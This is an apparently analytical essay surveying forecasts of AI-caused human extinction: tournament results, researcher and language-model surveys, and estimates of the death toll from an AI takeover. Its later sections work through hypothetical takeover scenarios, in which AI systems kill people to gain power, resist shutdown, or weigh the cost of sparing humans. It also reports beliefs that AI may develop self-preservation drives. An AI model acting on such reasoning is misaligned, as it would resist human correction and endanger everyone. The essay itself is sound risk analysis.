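The median does not show how widely the superforecasters disagreed. Their highest probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding several answers of exactly zero. David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% looked extreme among Carlsmith's reviewers, but at least a tenth of the superforecasters gave a lower number, though their question covered a narrower event with a later deadline. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, and two were far lower. For extinction by 2030, the experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

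Much of this range makes little difference to expected deaths. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in a million adds about 8,000 expected deaths, while raising it from 0.1% to 10% adds 792 million.

The spread also makes the choice of aggregation rule unusually important. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Among 88 people, one answer of 50% adds 0.57 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, which is more than the median of 0.38%. The institute's medians do not show how many people saw a large risk.

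Some of the variation may come from how people handle small numbers. The institute put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. The researchers then showed them a list of eight or ten rare events with known probabilities and had them answer in odds. The median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list, which suggests they meant "very unlikely" and took the number from the list. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried this on the experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities. The effect might be smaller for them, but even a much smaller one could change their medians severalfold.

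### Why months of argument changed so little

When participants first answered alone, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap had shrunk by about half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', and the superforecasters had moved away from the experts' initial estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

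Even the fall in the experts' median may be due to something other than persuasion. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and a median can change when people leave. Karger doubted that the dropouts would have changed their minds much if they had stayed. He also thought news of growing attention to AI safety might have reassured some experts.

Part of the trouble was the format. By the time the two groups met, participants had spent months working on many kinds of risk, and posting on the forum was optional at that stage. They argued in written comments, with no calls and no moderator to keep them on the point in dispute. Karger described unproductive exchanges in which an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's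 opinion was not evidence.

Both sides also had substantial arguments, which Hadshar summarises. The doubters stressed that killing everyone would be hard, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and humans would defend themselves. They also expected regulation to work and people to keep AI away from critical systems. The worried side replied that AI could use pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. They thought AI systems might act first to prevent humans from shutting them down, and that people would hand over critical systems because AI would run them more efficiently.

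Disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounts for only part of the gap. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. They differed more on how such systems would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament separated timing from danger more directly by asking participants how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The table compares their answers with their tournament forecasts.

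| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When both groups assume the same technology, the ratio between their estimates falls only from about nine to six. Their estimates are much closer with a later deadline, which suggests that many superforecasters thought AI would take longer to cause extinction.

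### Eight weeks on AI alone

Critics of the tournament suspected that the groups had not understood each other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that idea in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that worked only on AI. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups does not show how opinion divides among experts in general.

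The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Unlike Carlsmith's, this definition excludes a takeover in which most people survive and the economy keeps running. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, leaving a gap of about 20 percentage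 points. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said.

The groups also differed widely on a less extreme event, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median probability was 32%, and the sceptical group's was 1%. Multiplying these probabilities by 60% of the world's population gives at least 1.5 billion and at least 48 million expected deaths, respectively. The groups therefore disagree about much more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

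Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants understood each other, since both sides could summarise the opposing arguments well. Eight weeks may still have been too short, but nothing in the study suggests that more time would have resolved their disagreement.

Perhaps the groups disagreed because they expected different things from AI in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible indicators, and forecasters estimated how much the most promising ones would change their views. The researchers weighted each change by how likely the indicator was to occur, so a very unlikely event counted for little even if it would change forecasters' views a lot.

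The best indicator for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The reduction is small because the sceptics gave such a finding roughly a 1% chance. If it did happen, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If 2030 passed without it, the concerned participants would lower their estimates.

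Other indicators mattered to only one group. The concerned group wanted to know how alignment research would go, and the sceptics wanted to see whether anyone developed new lethal technologies or caught AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Faster economic growth and better performance on many tasks would not have changed either group's views much. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether people they trusted would change their minds.

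The groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a longer period. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of three severe harms in the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group gave 40%. These figures cannot be converted into death tolls, because well-being could collapse without anyone dying. But they show that most of the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well.

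Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, giving this a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. Some sceptics argued that thinking ability would not be enough without physical capabilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

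The two sides reached these dates from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from the arrival of humans on new continents, which drove many large mammals to extinction. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, such as Carlsmith's, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The events that either side expected by 2030 would not settle which starting point was better.

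### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, respectively.

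| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts clearly did better here, but four questions are limited evidence. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. The same advance in language models contributed to all four outcomes, though, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which would favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. That is a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress, which is a separate question from whether AI will kill people.

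Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts, who expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and such rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the trend rule.

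The institute then checked whether the people who had forecast these questions well held different views about 2100. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. One reason is that people who disagreed about the long-term danger from AI had often made similar short-term forecasts, so events up to 2025 could hardly have favoured one side over the other. Karger found this similarity when he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried.

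People with higher reciprocal scores, meaning those who better predicted others' answers, gave lower risks. Among the best-scoring fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. These scores offer limited guidance on whose forecasts to trust, partly because that fifth contained only five AI experts. The two groups were also equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

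The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Even if the superforecasters turn out to have greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress, their estimates of extinction need not rise to the experts' level, because in the survey after the tournament the two groups' estimates differed sixfold even when both assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

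## Similar survey questions put to different groups

In the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question about extinction, and their median answers differed eightfold. Other surveys have put a similar question to people who publish AI research, leaders in AI safety, language models and the audience at a book talk. The medians for these groups range from 5% to about 50%.

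The usual question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People could survive disempowerment, so the answers cannot be converted into death tolls.

| Group | Date | Answers | Median | Spread | How the question differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | Middle 90% from 0% to 70% | Standard wording, no deadline |
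| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | All answers from 5% to 95% | Any cause, not just AI; before 2100 |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% band | 57% of answers at 40% or higher | Assumed that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded; answers in bands |
| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% | Standard wording, plus requests for a range, a cause and an explanation |

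Differences in wording explain some of this gap, but probably much less of it than differences in who answered.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Katja Grace leads research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 she and her colleagues sent survey invitations to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The team paid participants, and about 15% of those invited (2,778 people) took part.

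*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers to four questions about extreme outcomes. Every participant received the first question below and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, how likely is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
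| How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| How likely is human inability to control AI to cause it? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third question should not have a higher median than the second. Its median was 10% rather than 5% because people answer in round numbers, so a small change in the share giving at least 10% was enough to double the median. That share was only four percentage points higher for the third question, which could be chance. The 100-year limit changed the share more, lowering it from 47% to 41%, but the median stayed at 5%.

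The means also differ. The second question's mean was 16.2%, more than three times its median, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The first question's mean was only 9%, even though respondents were told to assume that extremely capable AI would exist. One likely reason is that they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they had to assign some of it to the good ones. A journalist could therefore quote 5%, 9%, 10% or 16% from the same survey.

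Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such large effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged forecasts.

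People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller, as some members of the public apparently did in the tournament organisers' experiment. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 post on the survey's methods, Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' answers. Someone who guessed one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they meant a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

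### The 85% who did not take part

A low response rate distorts a survey only if the people who did not respond would have answered differently, which is called non-response bias. This bias could be large in the 2023 survey. Of those who answered the first question, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and they make up about 9% of everyone the team invited. Without any assumption about the 85% who did not answer, the share of all invited researchers who would say at least 5% could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

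Even a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents could change the median. Among respondents, 58% gave an estimate of at least 5%. If fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for the whole group would be below 5%, but up to half of AI researchers would still see a substantial risk.

Grace has several reasons to think the bias is small. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, which means few left when they saw the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest reason is that people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%. Some of the known biases would even lower the estimate. For example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risks.

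This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence about researchers who stayed away because they thought the exercise misguided, since participants' answers reveal little about what non-participants think. One of these researchers was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions.

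### Does the survey exaggerate the risk?

Dietterich explained his decision in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published soon after the first results in early 2024. He thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the sample left out conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior people with full inboxes would ignore the invitation, as she had.

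The survey's results weaken some of these criticisms. Only the first of the four questions assumed that such machines would exist, and the other three had medians at least as high. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in a separate survey by a University College London team, researchers who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely to see more benefits than risks, so the assumption need not alarm people. Van Erven's complaint applies less to the third question, which named loss of control as the cause and had the highest median, though that question did not specify how people would die. Seniority made little difference to the answers, but the omission of ethics conferences remains a fair criticism.

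Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders connected with effective altruism. Grace replied that such funding is easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying participants, which was meant to reduce bias. She told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk.

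Dietterich also doubted that most participants had carried out a careful risk analysis. Grace largely accepts this. She calls the numbers rough guesses and says the survey matters because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried. A median of 5% refutes that claim, even if 5% is a poor estimate of the danger. She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some participants wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers are often more concerned about those.

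An open question gives yet another impression. The University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". According to Grace, that survey had a response rate of 4%. Its result is compatible with hers, because someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something that is almost certain to happen. In the 2023 survey, 86% of participants thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern.

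In surveys by Grace and colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. They cite a 2019 survey of people who had published at two of the same conferences as their respondents, in which the median was 2%.

### Safety leaders and a Harvard audience

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nobody gave less than 5%, which was the median among AI researchers.

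The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pathogens, so it should have drawn higher answers than a question about AI alone. The deadline should have lowered them, though probably not by much, since the 100-year limit changed the researchers' answers little. People also understood disempowerment differently. One participant put the chance of extinction below 10% and attributed most of the remaining risk to disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

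Selection probably matters more than any of this. People who think the risk is negligible rarely build a career on reducing it, and the organisers then chose whom to invite from among those who did. The 25% is evidence of what leaders in the field believe, but not that studying the risk closely leads people to fear it, because many of them chose the work out of fear. Selection could also lower the estimates of AI researchers, since people who expect AI to end in disaster may avoid building it.

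The Harvard audience was a self-selected group of about 180 people who came on 11 March 2026 to hear Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's most pessimistic reviewers, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the discussion and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

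Their question copied the wording of the 2023 survey but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one of the main reasons for optimism, that governments might step in. People also had to choose one of seven bands, four of which were at 40% or higher. Anyone who treated the middle band as a moderate answer would have chosen 40–60%.

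The mean estimate rose only from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median moved up by one 20-point band, to 60–80%, because a small shift took the middle person across a boundary, as with the researchers' 5% and 10%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

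Another question in the same survey allows a cleaner comparison because it was put to three groups in identical wording. The question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the audience before the talk. The wording cannot explain the differences. Timing might explain part of them, but support was lower in 2024 than in 2023, so much of the rest must come from who answered.

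### Do 241 language models count as 241 opinions?

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question the researchers had answered, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the models' answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers'. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of the answers.

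Some of this agreement comes from the method. Kauk ran each model five times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation, whereas each researcher answered once. Each model's training text also contains the views of many people. If a model's answer is roughly an average of those views, different models will give similar answers even when those people disagree.

Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources make separate mistakes. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two models, the average of n models is worth about as much as the average of

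n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two. With 0.1, they are worth about ten. Nobody can measure r for a catastrophe that has not happened, but models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and that text probably includes the 2023 survey and its results. In 18% of cases the explanation that accompanied an answer referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

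Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written, as modified by the developers' training, rather than independent judgments. Two patterns are somewhat harder to explain as simple repetition. Typical answers rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Letting models reason more before answering barely changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the range they gave.

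More capable models may have some knowledge of what AI systems can do, or they may just reproduce more of the literature on AI risk, much of which worried people wrote. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether the answers persist, which could help to separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the 10% should carry almost no weight beyond the human estimates it probably came from. Adding 241 models to a panel of human experts would mostly count the same opinions again.

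### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation that nobody intended. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed in a similar way about how difficult alignment is.

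Most participants (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers' average response to the claim that people overstate the risks was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any objective. Participants who knew the term were less likely to think others overstate the risk.

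That link is weak, however, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme on AI risk, and they alone could have produced part of the correlation.

Field also ran an experiment in which participants read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention extinction. Their views barely changed, whichever they read. Reading for less than five minutes is a weak test, but eight weeks of argument hardly moved the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues either. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers have no firm opinion, but it does not seem to explain why well-informed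 people disagree.

### Support for slowing down

Researchers also answer survey questions about what they want to happen, which are easier to answer than questions about how likely extinction is. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

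By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Opinion seems to have shifted since 2023, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the 2023 question asked about AI progress in general and did not offer stopping as an option.

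Support for slowing down AI development does not imply any particular probability of extinction. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% may want to slow down because the stakes are so high, or because of concerns about misinformation or unemployment. Another who puts it at 20% may oppose a slowdown because they fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

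## How many people would die if AI took control

Most published estimates of AI risk, including Carlsmith's 5%, leave out how many people would die in a takeover. Expert panels have usually estimated the chance that harm would pass a threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 272 experts judged the chance of harms such as more than 1 million deaths. The few direct estimates of the share of humanity that would die come from individuals' essays and forum posts and range from about half to nearly everyone.

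### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that a takeover would, on average, kill about 50% of people now alive and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He described the essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

Greenblatt defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power when they badly defy their developers' intentions and no human group controls them. He excludes cases where AI systems gain power through trade with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. In a later forum exchange, he said he expected most of the deaths within a few years, but that full extinction might take considerably longer.

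The essay also defines death broadly. The definition includes changing people without their informed consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. It excludes uploading (copying a person's brain into a computer that runs the copy) if the person consents or would accept it on reflection.

Greenblatt considers three ways people might die. AI systems might kill people to gain or keep power. They might kill people as a by-product of industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. They might also kill or drastically alter people because of a preference about humans that they picked up in training.

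| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average |
| Gaining and keeping power | 5%, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | About 25% die on average, under the same condition |
| Wanting to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% die on average |

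In the 75% of takeovers that leave survivors, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share is therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% = 51%.

Industrial growth contributes the most to Greenblatt's estimate. He assumes that AI systems with complete power and no reason to spare people would kill everyone. But he gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight reason, because they care a little about humans or because someone else rewards them for keeping humans alive. He allows a 15% chance that a slight reason is not enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, several AIs might be racing one another, or an AI might never get round to such a minor goal. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72% chance that people survive the growth. The other 28% is close to his 25% chance that a large share of people die, which is slightly lower because some AIs might not want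 rapid growth.

### What it would cost an AI to spare people

The argument that people would survive depends on how little an AI would give up by keeping them alive. Greenblatt thinks that moving people into shelters would probably delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth as well would mean a larger loss, though probably still less than a billionth. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore keep them alive in shelters on a ruined planet.

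Several readers replied that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. An AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, yet still give up the humans to gain a galaxy. One reader compared this to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Unless the shopper also wants variety, they buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

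Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources no matter how much it could achieve with it. He thinks people often care this way, and that even people trying to maximise total welfare would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. His critics called this generalising from one example. In their view, people respect weaker beings partly because evolution made them social and partly because they are bad at grasping large quantities, and a highly capable AI might not have either trait.

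Even an AI that cared about humans might not keep them alive in a form they would want. It could store inactive copies of them or keep a few in something like a zoo. Greenblatt agreed that a copy nobody ever runs counts as a death. He also thought that respecting existing people's wishes was a fairly natural form of kindness, while one critic saw it as a very narrow target among all the things an AI might value.

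The other possible reason to spare people is trade. AI systems might later meet aliens who would reward them for keeping humans alive. They might also take part in acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate predict each other's choices and each do something the other wants. In the discussion under the essay, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AI systems would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive. If the AI systems cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome, he gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive.

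If the two reasons were independent, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to his original 85%. But the 75% has conditions attached, and he agreed that the two reasons are related, so the combined chance should be lower. By then he had also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, from about 25% to about 35%.

Much of the hope in his estimate therefore comes from possible trade with beings nobody has observed. A commenter on Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put the chance of an AI caring "even a little bit", for any of these reasons, at no more than 10–15%. Most of that came from possible trade with aliens, and only about one percentage point from preferences the AI acquired in training. The commenter argued that developers who managed to make an AI care about real people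 would probably also have prevented the takeover. This is a good reason to lower the estimated chance that an AI that has taken over would care about people, but it doesn't rule out an AI that acquired some concern for people and still wanted power.

### Deaths in the struggle for power

An AI that would spare people once it had control might still kill people to gain control. Greenblatt thinks gaining and keeping power could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because people could still attack it, sabotage its equipment or build a rival. A stronger one could gain control gradually, and killing many people early would only provoke resistance. He also points out that human coups usually kill a small share of the population and that their leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed.

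Critics replied that coup leaders need people to govern and countries to trade with, whereas an AI with enough robots would need neither. Coups are therefore weak evidence about AI takeovers. The argument from gradual control is better, because an AI that is already gaining power has little to gain from a war. But it holds only if the AI can safely wait, and an AI that fears a rival may be unable to. The risk of mass killing also depends on how many AIs there are. If each of five rogue AIs had an independent 10% chance of benefiting from mass killing, the chance that at least one did would be 41%.

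Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think humans would be very unlikely to survive such a takeover. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that one reason an AI would kill humans is that they would remain a threat, in particular because they could create other AIs. One reader replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put this at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

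### How the assumptions change the death toll

A simplified version of Greenblatt's reasoning shows how much depends on each disagreement. Let s be the chance that AI systems spare people during industrial growth, and let c be the share of people who die in the struggle for power. Suppose that everyone dies if the AI systems do not spare them. Then

share who die = (1 − s) + s × c.

This calculation leaves out AI systems that actively want to kill people and cases where industrial growth kills only some people. Even so, Greenblatt's inputs give 46%, close to his own total. The table changes one input at a time and keeps fixed his 15% chance that a slight reason to spare people is not enough.

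| Assumption | s | c | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original inputs | 72% | 25% | 46% |
| Nobody dies in the struggle | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Three quarters die in the struggle | 72% | 75% | 82% |
| AI systems spare people only if they care about them (35%), with no trade | 30% | 25% | 78% |
| A 10–15% chance of any reason to spare people | 9–13% | 25% | 90–94% |

An estimated death toll near 50% requires fairly optimistic assumptions about both the AI's motives and how violent the struggle would be. Pessimism about either is enough to raise the estimate to around 80% or more. Someone who finds acausal trade unconvincing but accepts the rest of Greenblatt's argument should expect a toll closer to 78%.

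### The reply that reaches 89%

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, his series of LessWrong posts, John Clark Levin thinks the death toll from an AI takeover would probably be either very small or close to total. He expects people to resist if they see AI systems making the planet uninhabitable. Either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths while they work, but deaths can rise very quickly once these systems fail.

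Levin compares an AI takeover to an aircraft accident. Most aircraft accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill an intermediate share, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill some passengers but not others. Levin thinks that, similarly, only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate what it would lose by sparing people, since current systems that defy humans often behave erratically or maliciously.

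The analogy is weaker for a whole planet than for an aircraft. People in different countries do not all face the same danger at once, and most wars and pandemics kill only part of a population. A war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would kill roughly 300 million people today. One participant in another forum discussion thought a very large war, or environmental damage as rival AIs raced to expand, could plausibly kill around a billion. The same figure appears in the headline of Scribner's *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (2026). But no war or pandemic has involved an opponent that could keep killing until nobody was left, which is the possibility that worries Levin.

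He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant. He gives an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From these he concludes that about 89% of people would die, on average, in a takeover. One can reproduce that number by treating every outcome that kills more than 1% of people as a takeover, and assuming an average toll of 50% in the intermediate cases:

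(0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50%) ÷ 0.37 = 89%.

This calculation leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt includes. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. If 29 were, it would fall to 50%, matching Greenblatt's. Part of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from what each man counts as a takeover. Using Levin's probabilities directly avoids this problem. They imply that 33% of humanity dies on average, or 2.64 billion of 8 billion people.

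### From takeover to expected deaths

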